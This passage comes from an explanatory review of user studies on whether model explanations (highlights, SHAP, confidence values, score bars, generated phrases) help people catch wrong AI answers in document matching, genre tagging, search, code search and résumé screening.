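The highlights made people faster and more inclined to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points when the model was right and fell by 17.4 points when it was wrong. At these rates, highlights raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to help in practice because models are usually right. But on the hard matching questions, the scores were right only a third of the time, so a similar increase in trust would lower accuracy considerably.

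Highlights may increase trust in a model even if they contain no information. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The model was much better than people at this task, so the random highlighting may have helped by making people more willing to accept the model's answer.

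In *HANSEL* (2026), people checked the answers of a web-browsing AI system with or without interactive evidence for each answer. They judged 67.9% of the wrong answers correctly with the evidence and 60.7% without it. The overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the evidence made people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *PageGuide* (2026), highlighted evidence cut the average time for checking an answer from 73 to 67 seconds, but people spent about as long on wrong answers as they did without it. Highlights may therefore help people confirm right answers faster more than they help them find errors faster.

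### Was the comparison fair to SHAP?

Kim and colleagues applied SHAP to the whole summary and displayed its output unedited, while their own methods took the summary one sentence at a time and marked a few passages for each. A defender of SHAP could object that this put it at a disadvantage. They reply that the affinity score covers the whole summary, so running SHAP on single sentences would depart from its intended use. They defend the use of BERTSum similarly, saying that a summariser is meant to take in a whole document.

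This is good evidence on whether a standard explanation, used as its designers intended, helps people match documents, but not on whether feature attribution could help in some other form. If SHAP had explained how similar each article was to the summary's third sentence, it might well have shaded the words about the rivers. The experiment had no group that used this version. If such a group had done as well as Semantic, much of Semantic's advantage would have come from splitting up the summary rather than from abandoning explanation.

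Kim and colleagues partly accept the objection to the unedited display. They acknowledge that SHAP's output may need further processing to make it more concise, and they leave the effect of the amount of highlighting to future research. For instance, a designer could shade only the words with the highest credits, or add up the credits in each sentence and mark the top three sentences. Either change would reduce the clutter, but it would highlight the river sentence only if its words already had high credits.

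The questions may also have favoured the purpose-built methods. In the Calbuco example, the detail that Kim and colleagues added to the summary has its own sentence, so Co-occurrence and Semantic were certain to give it some highlights. These methods might have done worse if the deciding fact had been a single word in a long sentence about something else. The results are therefore good evidence against using SHAP's default output for this task, but much weaker evidence against feature attribution in general.

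### Can people check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a general theory of when explanations improve decisions. By improvement they mean that a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do better than both, the person has to accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones.
2. That requires some way of checking each answer. A person who cannot check can only trust the model, and do no better than it does, or ignore it, and do no better than they would alone.
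3. Checking an answer is useful only if it takes less effort than working it out from scratch.
4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which rarely settles whether the answer is right. A model can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one.
5. Explanations therefore help only to the extent that they make the answer easy to check, and most of them do not.

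The main example is a maze. If a model's only output is that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to be sure, but if the model draws the path, the person can follow it to check whether it hits a wall. On this view, an explanation can be useful for a single decision even if it does not describe how the model found its answer.

Fok and Weld then give the maze three exits and ask the person which is closest. They predict that drawing the path to the recommended exit would not help much, since the person would still have to find the paths to the other two, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test this prediction. Document matching has a similar structure, because knowing why one article scored highly is of little use without knowing whether another fits better.

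As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In their judgement, the explanations made the answer checkable in five cases, and in all five the person and model together outperformed either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence. The division is impressively clean, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known. A meta-analysis of 370 studies, cited by Guo and colleagues, also found that explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

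The news-article experiment isn't in the list of 29, although Fok and Weld cite the preprint by Kim and colleagues as an example of explanations failing to help. Its results fit their theory well. SHAP's shading shows what raised or lowered a score, but participants cannot tell from it whether an article contains everything in the summary. Nor can they tell from BERTSum's sentences if those omit the deciding detail. Semantic and Co-occurrence make this easier to check by directing the reader to the places in all three articles where each part of the summary ought to appear.

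The theory can also explain the harm. Fok and Weld argue that explanations tend to increase trust in a model whether or not it is right, which improves results when the model is better than the person and worsens them when it is not. On the hard questions, the scores were right 33.3% of the time and the control group 46.6%, so greater trust should have lowered accuracy. But this assumes that SHAP users relied on the scores, which cannot be confirmed from the averages.

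People shown Semantic highlights were more accurate than both the affinity scores and the control group. This does not strictly meet Fok and Weld's standard, because everyone, including the control group, saw the scores. But the scores were no better than chance on the hard questions, so people without them would probably not have reached 58.6%.

The 41% error rate also shows that checking remained unreliable, even though the highlights made it easier. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's view that checkability is a matter of degree. An explanation can also make it possible to confirm something but not to rule it out. A drawn path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, finding the sentence about the rivers confirms that an article contains that detail. If the highlights in another article show nothing about rivers,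 the detail may be absent or the software may have missed it.

### An objection to the theory

Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must let people check a model's answers. They start with an ideal reasoner who can extract everything relevant from the documents. An explanation is computed from the documents and the model's output, so it gives this reasoner no new information. It can help real people only because they fail to use all the information available to them. On this view, an explanation could be useful just by prompting people to look more closely, even if they still couldn't check the answer. For example, a warning that a model is often wrong doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct, but it may lead people to rely more on their own knowledge.

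On the hard questions, a person who reads nothing can expect to get 33.3% right, and an ideal reader would get 100%, since only one article fits each summary. Reading can therefore add at most 66.7 percentage points. The control group gained 13.3 of these points, or 20% of the possible gain. The Semantic group achieved 38% of the possible gain, nearly twice the control group's share but still less than half. The BERTSum group achieved 5% and the SHAP group 3%.

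SHAP could have helped in the way Guo and colleagues describe. If people had noticed that the shading was mostly on words common to all three articles, they might have ignored the scores and read more carefully. The SHAP group's lower accuracy and shorter times suggest that few did. But the failure of one display does not show that such help is impossible. The experiment gives stronger support to Fok and Weld's claim that checkable highlights help than to their claim that nothing else does.

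Nguyen and colleagues tested highlights that linked each answer to facts in the question. Although these links look like an aid to checking, they made people worse at spotting wrong answers. Fok and Weld could reasonably reply that the links showed which facts the model had used, not whether it had reasoned correctly from them. But if researchers decide whether an explanation is checkable only after seeing whether it helped, no result could disprove their theory. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by designing their own two methods to let people check every detail of the summary, and by registering their accuracy tests before they knew whether the methods would work.

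## Checking movie genres against plot summaries

SHAP's highlights explained the model's scores and made people worse at choosing between news articles. But Qu, Arguello and Wang found in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (2021) that model-generated highlights can also help a little. Their participants just had to accept or reject one document at a time, and the benefit was clear only when they could also see the model's confidence.

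The experiment was about the category filters that many search engines provide for narrowing results. In large collections, a model often assigns the categories. When Qu and colleagues searched for "document classification interface" on Microsoft Academic, a search engine for research papers, it offered the topic "Interface (Java)". The page didn't explain whether the papers involved the Java programming language or the topic had been assigned by mistake because "interface" has more than one meaning.

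Participants imagined that they wanted a film in two or three genres, such as comedy and romance. They read the plot summary of a film that a model had assigned to all of these genres and decided whether the assignment was correct. A single wrong genre made the whole assignment wrong. In this task, the genres are the query and the plot summary is the only candidate document.

### Four interfaces, forty films

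Qu and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Each person judged 40 films, ten with each of four interfaces:

- a plain one, with the plot and the assigned genres
- one that added the model's confidence in each genre, as a bar from 0% to 100%
- one that highlighted the sentences that had most influenced the model
- one with both confidence values and highlights

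In every set of ten films, five of the assignments were wrong. Participants knew that the system sometimes made mistakes, but not how often. Four people judged each set, each with a different interface, so no interface was tested on easier films than another. Each person also used all four interfaces, so differences between careful and careless readers largely cancel out.

The ground truth came from the genre labels in a collection of Wikipedia plot summaries. A summary can easily leave out the details that justify a film's label, and the labels may be incomplete. Nobody could therefore be expected to get every answer right, although a careful enough reader could do so in the news-article task.

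### Running a plot classifier on single sentences

Qu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 16 genres, using a method called logistic regression. The classifier ignores word order and gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word counts as evidence for the genre and negative if it counts against. It adds up the weights of the words in a plot, plus a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

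p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The system assigned a film to every genre with a probability above 0.5. These probabilities were also the confidence values that participants saw.

To produce the highlights, Qu and colleagues ran the same classifier on one sentence at a time, as if the sentence were a complete plot. The classifier had learned only from whole plots, but it can score a text of any length because it just adds up weights. They then rescaled each sentence's probability:

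strength = max(0, p − 0.5) / 0.5

One plot in the experiment had a sentence about "an L.A. insurance agent with a problem on his hands". Suppose the weights for the genre Crime, invented for this example, are 2.4 for "agent", 0.6 for "problem" and zero for the other words, and the constant is −0.5. The total is 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92 and a strength of 0.85. The experiment used five levels of shading, and this sentence would get the brightest. A sentence with a probability of 0.5 or less has a strength of zero and gets no colour.

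Participants clicked on a genre to see its highlights, which showed only the evidence for that genre. A sentence that counted heavily against Crime, for example, looked the same as an irrelevant one.

### How many wrong genres people accepted

Accuracy was 57.7% with the plain interface and 62.2% with both highlights and confidence values. This difference was statistically significant but amounts to only about one more correct decision in every 22 films. With highlights alone, accuracy was 60.4%, which was not significantly better than with the plain interface. Confidence values alone made no difference.

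The table also gives recall, the share of right assignments that people accepted, and precision, the share of accepted assignments that were right.

| | Plain | Confidence values | Highlights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Agreement with the system | 73.3% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Recall | 81.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Precision | 55.9% | 55.3% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
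| Wrong assignments accepted (calculated) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 59.4% | 58.9% |
| Seconds per film | 43.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 45.0 |

Qu and colleagues do not report the share of wrong assignments that people accepted, but it follows from their other figures. Half the assignments were right and half were wrong, so the agreement rate is the average of the acceptance rates for the two halves:

agreement = ½ × recall + ½ × wrong assignments accepted

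The share of wrong assignments that people accepted equals twice the agreement rate minus recall. With the plain interface, people accepted 65.6% of wrong assignments (2 × 73.3 − 81.0). With both features, the most help they were given, they still accepted 58.9% (2 × 71.0 − 83.1).

People using both features accepted 59% of the wrong genre assignments. Qu and colleagues write that participants in the best case "still accepted about 40% false positives", which sounds much better, but that figure fits the share of accepted assignments that were wrong (100% minus the precision of 59.7%). Out of 100 films, people using both features accepted about 42 of the 50 right assignments and 29 of the 50 wrong ones, so wrong assignments made up roughly 40% of the 71 they accepted.

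By this calculation, highlights alone reduced the acceptance of mistakes as much as both features did. The remaining advantage of having both features came from people accepting more of the right assignments, although none of the differences in recall was significant. Qu and colleagues also calculated a score that compares each person with the other three who judged the same ten films, with 0 for the least accurate and 1 for the most accurate. The average was 0.61 with both features and 0.51 with highlights alone, a significant difference. This score allows for some films being harder than others, but it magnifies small gaps. If the four people got five, six, six and seven films right, their scores would be 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

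Confidence values helped only in combination with highlights. Qu and colleagues suggest that people used the values to decide how to use the highlights, either as a quick check on a confident prediction or as a reason to question an unsure one. Consistent with this, people concentrated their use of the highlights on particular genres more when they had both features than when they had highlights alone. On their own, the confidence values may have been too reassuring. The system only assigned genres above 50%, so every confidence bar was more than half full. Yet if the errors are independent, a film with three genres at 70% each has only about a one in three chance of belonging to all of them (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

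### The habit of agreeing

With every interface, people agreed with the system about 70% to 75% of the time, although it was right only 50% of the time. Telling them the error rate might not have helped much. In *QED* (2020), 354 people judged whether a system had answered questions correctly from a passage of text. They knew it was wrong about half the time but still marked about 71% of its answers as correct.

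Highlights had a similar effect in the two experiments. In *QED*, participants who saw highlights linking things mentioned in the question to the same things in the passage spotted 49.7% of the wrong answers, compared with about 45% for those who saw only the answer marked. Accuracy on right answers stayed at around 90%. Researchers made these highlights by hand to imitate a system that reasons well, so the highlights were probably better than what most software would produce.

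The movie results also depend on how often the system was wrong. A person who accepted every assignment would have been 50% accurate, and people using both features easily beat that. But if people kept accepting 83.1% of right assignments and 58.9% of wrong ones, accepting everything would be more accurate than checking once the system was right more than about 71% of the time. People might behave differently with a better system.

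Highlights may be most useful for unfamiliar categories. For films that the system labelled as period pieces, accuracy was 38.1% with the plain interface and 51.9% with both features. Qu and colleagues suggest that people learned from the highlighted sentences what the genre means: a film set in the past whose historical setting matters to the plot. However, this was the only one of 16 genres with a significant extra benefit, so the result could easily be a false positive.

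### How a highlight can expose an error

The system wrongly assigned the film about the insurance agent to the genre Crime, and it highlighted that sentence as the most influential. Qu and colleagues think the word "agent" was responsible, since it probably appears in many plots about secret agents or federal agents and the classifier ignores the neighbouring word "insurance". A person who reads the sentence notices the mistake at once and can infer that, if this is the best evidence for Crime in the plot, the genre is probably wrong.

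This resembles what Fok and Weld call the best case for explanations that show which features mattered to a model, in which the person sees an obvious flaw in the model's reasoning and disregards its recommendation. But seeing the flaw doesn't show whether the answer is right. An insurance agent with a problem could turn out to be a murderer, and the classifier might have missed the relevant sentence because of its unusual wording. To rule that out, the person has to read the rest of the plot.

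A highlight can also look strange when the model's prediction is correct. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, give the example of the word "fit" in reviews of car products. It sounds positive but predicts a negative review, because customers tend to mention the fit only when a product doesn't fit. Someone who rejected the model's prediction because of this word would often be wrong. People can also accept highlights too readily. In an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, cited in the 2024 paper, participants who saw randomly highlighted words made up reasons why those words mattered.

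### Ratings rose more clearly than accuracy

After each set of ten films, participants rated the interface on a seven-point scale.

| | Plain | Confidence values | Highlights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's predictions are understandable | 3.92 | 4.78 | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| The task was difficult | 4.17 | 3.66 | 3.32 | 3.61 |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 5.63 | 5.82 | 5.98 | 6.03 |
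| Workload | 3.66 | 3.36 | 3.22 | 3.25 |

Confidence values alone made the predictions seem significantly more understandable and the task significantly easier, yet accuracy was 57.7% with or without them. Highlights alone improved every rating, but their effect on accuracy could have been due to chance. People were fairly satisfied with their performance on the plain interface, even though they did only slightly better than random guessing.

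Written explanations can have a similar effect on confidence. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right, before and after seeing a language model's label and reasons. Their confidence rose whether or not the model's label matched the one based on the article's publisher. The odds of switching answers were about three times higher with detailed explanations than with brief ones. Political leaning has no firm ground truth, so this experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about accuracy.

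### What people did with the highlights

Averages don't show how people used the two features, so Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, ran a smaller laboratory study and interviewed every participant afterwards. The 30 participants all had or were studying for a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field. They judged whether abstracts of medical articles belonged to topics, such as mortality, that a classifier had assigned. Half of these assignments were wrong. Each person judged 12 abstracts with a plain interface and 12 with both confidence values and highlights.

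Accuracy was 60.0% with the plain interface and 63.1% with both features. This gain was nearly as large as the one in the movie experiment, but it was not significant, and a study of 30 people would be unlikely to detect a gain of this size. Participants took significantly longer with the features, 120 seconds per abstract instead of 105. Their confidence ratings still rose from 3.70 to 5.17 out of 7, and their understandability ratings from 3.28 to 5.33.

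Sixteen of the 30 said that the highlights affected how they read. Some started with the highlighted sentences or spent more time on them, and some read nothing else. Eleven said that the highlights made them faster, although the group as a whole was slower. In the interviews, people said they tried to work out whether they could trust the features, and many said they made up their own minds first and then used the highlights as a check, which may explain some of the extra time. Sixteen people used the highlights to learn about the subject. One noticed that "plasma" kept appearing in highlighted sentences for hematology, the study of blood, and from then on took it as a sign of that topic.

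Twenty-five people used the highlights to question the system's prediction. In one case, a highlighted sentence contained words related to the topic but was only about future research, which showed why the system was wrong. Other participants repeated the system's mistake. They saw high confidence and the right keywords in brightly highlighted sentences, and agreed without checking whether those sentences described the article's main subject. Highlighting a misleading sentence can therefore help people catch an error or lead them to accept it, depending on how carefully they read the sentence.

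Other mistakes came from misreading the display. Some people took a confidence value of 50% to mean "somewhat confident", when it meant that the system rated the topic as equally likely to be right or wrong. Two rejected correct topics only because the confidence was close to 60%. Two others avoided the highlights whenever confidence was low, although the highlighted sentences could still have been the most relevant ones in the abstract. Ten lost trust in the system after it highlighted something that made no sense, and one of them stopped using the features.

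### Why these highlights did better than SHAP's

The movie and news-article experiments differ in several ways that could explain why the model's highlights helped in one and did harm in the other. One difference is the decision people make. They can reject a film because of a single badly supported genre, and clicking on that genre shows its support. When they choose among three articles, weak support for one is little reason to reject it, because the other two may have even weaker support.

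The size of the highlighted unit probably matters too. A highlighted sentence shows "agent" together with "insurance", while the word-by-word SHAP display that Kim and colleagues tested gives readers little reason to read the words around a highlighted one. Participants in the movie experiment also spent more time on each text: about 45 seconds on one plot, compared with about 42 seconds on three articles for the control group in the news-article experiment. A person who reads most of the text can still find something important that the highlights miss.

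The movie highlights also showed separate evidence for each genre. The purpose-built methods that raised accuracy on the news articles likewise dealt with one part of the query at a time. This similarity makes it more plausible that SHAP would have done better if applied sentence by sentence. But no experiment here varied one of these features while keeping the others fixed, so their separate effects are unknown. Earlier experiments in which people judged single texts with highlights mostly found no gain in accuracy, so asking a yes-or-no question is not enough by itself to make highlights useful.

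A more recent study suggests that evidence saves time mainly when documents are long. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether debt-collection cases meet each of a list of legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages per case. For every requirement, a language model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and cites passages, which the tool highlights in the original files after confirming that they appear there. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement than those without it. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching. A movie plot of at most 40 sentences requires much less searching, which may be why highlights did not make people faster at checking genres. However, the students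 without the tool saw no recommendations, so the gains in the trial could have come from the recommendations, the highlighted evidence, or both. In the movie experiment, everyone saw the system's genres, so any gain came from the confidence values and highlights.

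## Explaining search results

A search query is often only a few words long, so it gives software far less to compare with a document than a news summary or a set of genres does. Most search engines already help people decide which results to open by showing snippets, short extracts from each document with the query words highlighted.

People generally find snippets clear. Mi and Jiang (2019), in *Understanding the Interpretability of Search Result Summaries*, had 40 people at an American university search with Bing and then rate 1,252 of the results. Participants agreed that they could see why the engine had returned 87% of these results, and that they could judge the usefulness of 74% without opening them. They were more likely to click on results they rated highly on either point, even among results that looked equally useful. Mi and Jiang did not test whether the participants' judgements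 were right.

An explanation can change which results people click on even when there is no right answer, so clicks alone cannot show that people chose well. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), 203 people searched for material on school uniforms, atheism or intellectual property. They clicked on a more varied set of results when the page showed whether each one was for, against or neutral.

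### Splitting a score into words

Ramos and Eickhoff (2020), in *Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust*, tested an explanation of the ranking itself. Next to each result they put a bar whose coloured segments showed how much each query word had added to the document's score. Their search engine used BM25, a standard formula that rewards documents for containing the query words, especially rare ones. For a query Q with the words q₁ to qₙ, the score of document D is

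score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(qᵢ) × f(qᵢ, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(qᵢ, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl) ]

IDF(qᵢ) = log [ (N − n(qᵢ) + 0.5) / (n(qᵢ) + 0.5) ]

IDF weights a word by its rarity. It depends on N, the number of documents in the collection, and n(qᵢ), the number that contain the word. The rest of the formula is a frequency factor based on f(qᵢ, D), the number of times the word appears in the document. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeated mentions stop adding to the score. The constant b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of documents longer than the average length, avgdl.

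Suppose a collection has 1,000 articles, of which 20 contain "aeroelastic" (a term for the way structures bend in an airflow) and 200 contain "aircraft". Someone searches for both words. One article of average length uses "aeroelastic" twice and "aircraft" five times. With k₁ at 1.2, a common setting, and natural logarithms, its score is 7.8:

| Query word | Rarity weight | Frequency factor | Contribution |
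|---|---|---|---|
| aeroelastic | log(980.5 / 20.5) = 3.87 | 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2) = 1.38 | 5.3 |
| aircraft | log(800.5 / 200.5) = 1.38 | 5 × 2.2 / (5 + 1.2) = 1.77 | 2.5 |

The score is a sum with one term for each query word, and no term depends on the other words in the query. Dropping "aircraft" therefore lowers this article's score by 2.5, whatever else the person typed. SHAP's averaging over orders is unnecessary here because every order gives the same answer, and the Shapley value of a query word is its term in the sum.

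Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. The bars are faithful by construction, whereas SHAP has to approximate when it explains a neural network. Heuss, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Report on the Workshop on Explainability in Information Retrieval (WExIR)*, recommend evaluating faithfulness separately from usefulness to the reader, and the bars illustrate why. A long segment for "aeroelastic" means that the word raised the score, but the article may mention aeroelastic problems only to exclude them.

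### Three interfaces for aerospace articles

Ramos and Eickhoff recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 people for each of three interfaces. One interface listed only article titles, another added 50-word abstracts, and the third added both abstracts and bars. All three used the same ranking.

The articles were about aerospace engineering, a subject few participants were likely to know. They had to find out what structural and aeroelastic problems high-speed aircraft face. They wrote their own queries, opened and bookmarked articles, and took a multiple-choice quiz when they felt ready. Anyone who failed went back to searching and could try the quiz up to three more times. Ramos and Eickhoff excluded people who failed all four attempts.

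| | Titles | Titles and abstracts | Titles, abstracts and bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average session | 85.9 seconds | 70.7 seconds | 67.6 seconds |
| Average survey rating (out of 5) | 3.25 | 3.09 | 3.79 |
| Frustration score | 9.30 | 10.42 | 7.42 |

Sessions with bars were 18.3 seconds shorter than sessions with titles alone, but that comparison also includes the effect of the abstracts. The fair comparison is with titles and abstracts, since real search engines already show some text from each document. The bars saved 3.1 seconds, or about 4%, compared with that interface. Ramos and Eickhoff say the sessions with bars were significantly shorter than both others, but they give no p-value for the times and no measure of how much individual times varied. The 3.1-second difference between groups of 50 could easily be due to chance.

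Quiz results were very similar across the three groups, with no significant difference in the number of correct answers or attempts. The rules made a difference unlikely, because everyone in the analysis had eventually passed. Ramos and Eickhoff meant the quiz mainly to screen out people who weren't trying.

A quiz also measures what people learned, not whether each article they chose was relevant. Someone could open four useless articles and one good one and still pass. Ramos and Eickhoff recorded which articles people opened and bookmarked but do not report how many were relevant, so the experiment gives no evidence that the bars made people better or worse at matching documents to the question.

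The bars had a much clearer advantage in the ratings. Participants rated their agreement with eight statements about the search engine, and the bars scored significantly higher than titles and abstracts alone on seven of them. The clearest difference was on whether the application explained its rankings. People who saw the bars also agreed more strongly that the ranking reflected how trustworthy the results were. Yet the search engine used the same ranking method, BM25, for everyone, and BM25 does not assess whether an article is true.

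People rated titles alone slightly higher than titles with abstracts, even though sessions with titles alone took 15 seconds longer, so speed does not explain the ratings. Chen and Eickhoff (2023) later developed a score for how explainable a search engine is and showed in a crowdsourced study that it distinguishes explainable systems from others. Such a score can measure whether users understand an explanation, but testing whether the explanation helps them choose better documents requires a task with right answers.

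### A phrase for each document

Rahimi, Kim and colleagues (2021) did use such a task in *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries*. They argue that explanations based on matching words tell people little, citing a study by Thomas and colleagues (2019) in which search users found such matches obvious. Their software, GenEx, generates a phrase of up to four words to describe which aspect of the query a document covers. For the query "Obamacare" and a document about an additional tax on income, a good phrase would be "impacts on medicare tax".

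GenEx is a neural network that generates phrases from the query and the document, without any information about how the search engine ranked the document. Its phrases are therefore very short, query-focused summaries and do not explain the search engine's score. GenEx was trained mainly on 6.4 million sections of Wikipedia articles, with the article's title as the query, the section as the document and the section's heading as the target phrase. When generating a phrase, it masks the query words so that the phrase is more likely to add new information.

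Before building GenEx, Rahimi and colleagues tested whether such phrases would help. They took 36 Wikipedia articles and treated each section as a separate document. In each question, people saw the article's title as the query, a description of the aspect to look for, and five results from that article, one of which was right. For an article about a city, the aspect might be its transport system, and the wrong results might be the sections on climate, history, schools and sport. Fifty-one crowdworkers made 1,440 choices, half with snippets alone and half with snippets and phrases. Three people answered each of the 240 questions in each condition.

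| | Snippets | Snippets and phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 66% | 91% |
| Questions that most people got right | 168 of 240 | 224 of 240 |
| Average time for a correct choice | 35.7 seconds | 23.1 seconds |

This gain in accuracy is larger than that from any of the highlights in the news-article experiment. People also took 35% less time, or 22% less if the times are averaged differently. Rahimi and colleagues rejected a set of four answers if more than two were wrong, unless the person gave a good reason for finding no relevant document. This rule probably removed more sets from the snippet condition, so the true gain could be larger.

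However, Rahimi and colleagues simulated the phrases instead of generating them with GenEx, apparently by using the section headings. If so, a person looking for a city's transport system would have seen one result labelled "Transport", which almost reveals the answer. The snippets were also at a disadvantage because the software chose them to fit the article's title, which was the subject of all five sections. The experiment shows how much an accurate label can help when candidates share a topic, but not how much GenEx helps.

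GenEx's real phrases were much less reliable. Rahimi and colleagues compared them with reference phrases using ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words between two texts from 0 to 1. GenEx scored 0.36 on Wikipedia sections and only 0.06 on general web pages. Some low scores reflect imprecise reference phrases, and a good phrase can score low because it uses different words from the reference. But some phrases were unhelpful. For the query "OCD", GenEx described a page about the disorder as "obsessive", which only spells out part of the abbreviation.

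Crowdworkers voted on which of two explanations was better for each of 75 pairs of queries and documents. Most voters preferred GenEx's phrases in 73% of cases and keywords from a program called TextRank in 20%. GenEx also beat LIME, a feature attribution method, by 50% to 32%. On a five-point scale where 3 meant "acceptable", GenEx's phrases averaged 4.06 for grammar, 3.23 for relevance to the query and 3.07 for relevance to the document. However, the crowdworkers did not use the phrases to choose between documents, and a person can prefer a fluent phrase that points to the wrong document.

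Rahimi and colleagues write in their abstract that adding GenEx explanations "greatly impacts user satisfaction and search performance". Neither experiment measured satisfaction, and the evidence on performance comes from the simulated phrases.

### Finding the right piece of code

A more recent experiment, in *XSearch* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measured how often people chose correctly when working software produced the explanations. It studied code search, in which a programmer describes a function in ordinary language and the search engine looks for code that performs it. As with prose documents, a candidate can meet part of a query and miss the rest. One query asked for code that merges two dictionaries (lists of labelled values) and overwrites existing entries. Two candidates merged dictionaries, but only one overwrote the entries.

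XSearch first divides the query into concepts, such as "merge dictionaries" and "overwrite existing keys". It then finds the line of code most similar to each concept and averages these similarities:

sim(q, c) = (1/K) × Σ maxₗ cos(hₖ, eₗ)

Here K is the number of concepts, hₖ is the vector for concept k, and eₗ is the vector for line l of the code. Like BM25, this score splits exactly into parts, one for each concept. Each part also points to a particular line, so, as with ColBERT, the same display explains the score and shows people where to check it. The explanation is faithful only down to the level of concepts and lines, because people can't see why the network rates a line as similar to a concept.

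Twenty students and researchers each answered 20 questions by picking the one correct piece of code from five candidates. The four wrong candidates were those that another search model had ranked highest. The ten people in the control group, who saw no explanations, were right 69.5% of the time and took about 48 minutes. The ten who saw XSearch's highlights were right 80.0% of the time and took about 30 minutes. Both differences were statistically significant. In interviews, people from the control group said they had often picked code because it shared keywords with the query.

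The 10.5-point gain is close to the 12 points that Semantic highlights added on the hard news questions. Both methods take the query one part at a time, so the results support each other, although the XSearch experiment was much smaller.

Liu and colleagues also report that highlights helped people of intermediate experience outperform experts who worked without them, with 85% accuracy against 67%. Only one set of subgroup sizes is consistent with both the subgroup averages and the overall accuracy figures. The control group had six novices, one intermediate and three experts, while the group with highlights had four, one and five. The claim about intermediates is therefore based on one person in each group. Without those two people, the overall gain falls to 7.2 points. Novices were faster with the highlights but only 1.25 points more accurate.

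It is also unclear how much people contributed to the result. Liu and colleagues do not report how often XSearch gave the right candidate the highest score on these 20 questions. If it usually did, people could have reached 80% by picking the code whose highlights covered the query most fully, without checking any lines.

According to Heuss and colleagues, researchers at the 2025 workshop said that working search engines rarely offer explanations and that people make little use of them when they do. The researchers suggested that the novelty may wear off, or that the explanations don't help people decide what to do next. The bars that Ramos and Eickhoff tested could have both problems. Each participant used them for about a minute, which is too short for the novelty to wear off, and someone who sees a long segment for "aeroelastic" still has to read the article.

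## Choosing job applicants with explained advice

In recruitment, the job description is the query document and each résumé is a candidate document. Recruiters spend less than a minute on the average résumé, according to a study that Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) cite in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. A model's recommendation can therefore strongly influence their decision, and a wrong one can lead them to reject a suitable applicant. Cecil and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation in three experiments, and neither helped people notice when the recommendation was wrong.

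### Sixteen résumés and a list of criteria

Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They read 16 two-page résumés and used a list of selection criteria to mark each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. Cecil and colleagues wrote the résumés so that half of the applicants met the criteria. A decision was correct if it agreed with the criteria, however promising the applicant looked otherwise. Everyone first practised on two résumés and learned whether their answers were right.

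The control group saw only the résumés and criteria. The other participants also saw advice on each applicant, supposedly from a new colleague or from a screening program named AI-Hire. In fact, Cecil and colleagues decided in advance that three quarters of the advice would be right, so someone who followed all of it would have been 75% accurate. They chose at random which résumés would get the wrong advice.

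They ran five experiments with 1,403 people in total. They pre-registered three, and the other two were replications. The last two columns below cover everyone who received advice, with or without an explanation.

| Participants and conditions | No advice | AI advice | AI advice with explanation | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students, 45 seconds per résumé | 68.2% | 67.4% | – | 72.7% | 57.6% |
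| 242 human-resources staff, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 68.1% | – | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| 328 students, heatmaps, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| 143 students, heatmaps, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| 320 students, charts | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Correct advice raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points compared with the control group, and wrong advice lowered it by 9 to 12 points. Correct advice was three times as common, so the two effects largely cancelled out. No group reached the 75% accuracy that people could have achieved by always following the advice without reading anything.

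When the advice was wrong, people followed it 37% to 44% of the time. The control group misjudged 27% to 32% of the résumés without any advice, so not all of these errors were overreliance. The advice itself accounts for roughly ten points of the error rate. In the first experiment, people who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as people who followed correct advice, so they probably hadn't noticed the mistake.

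### What the heatmaps and charts added

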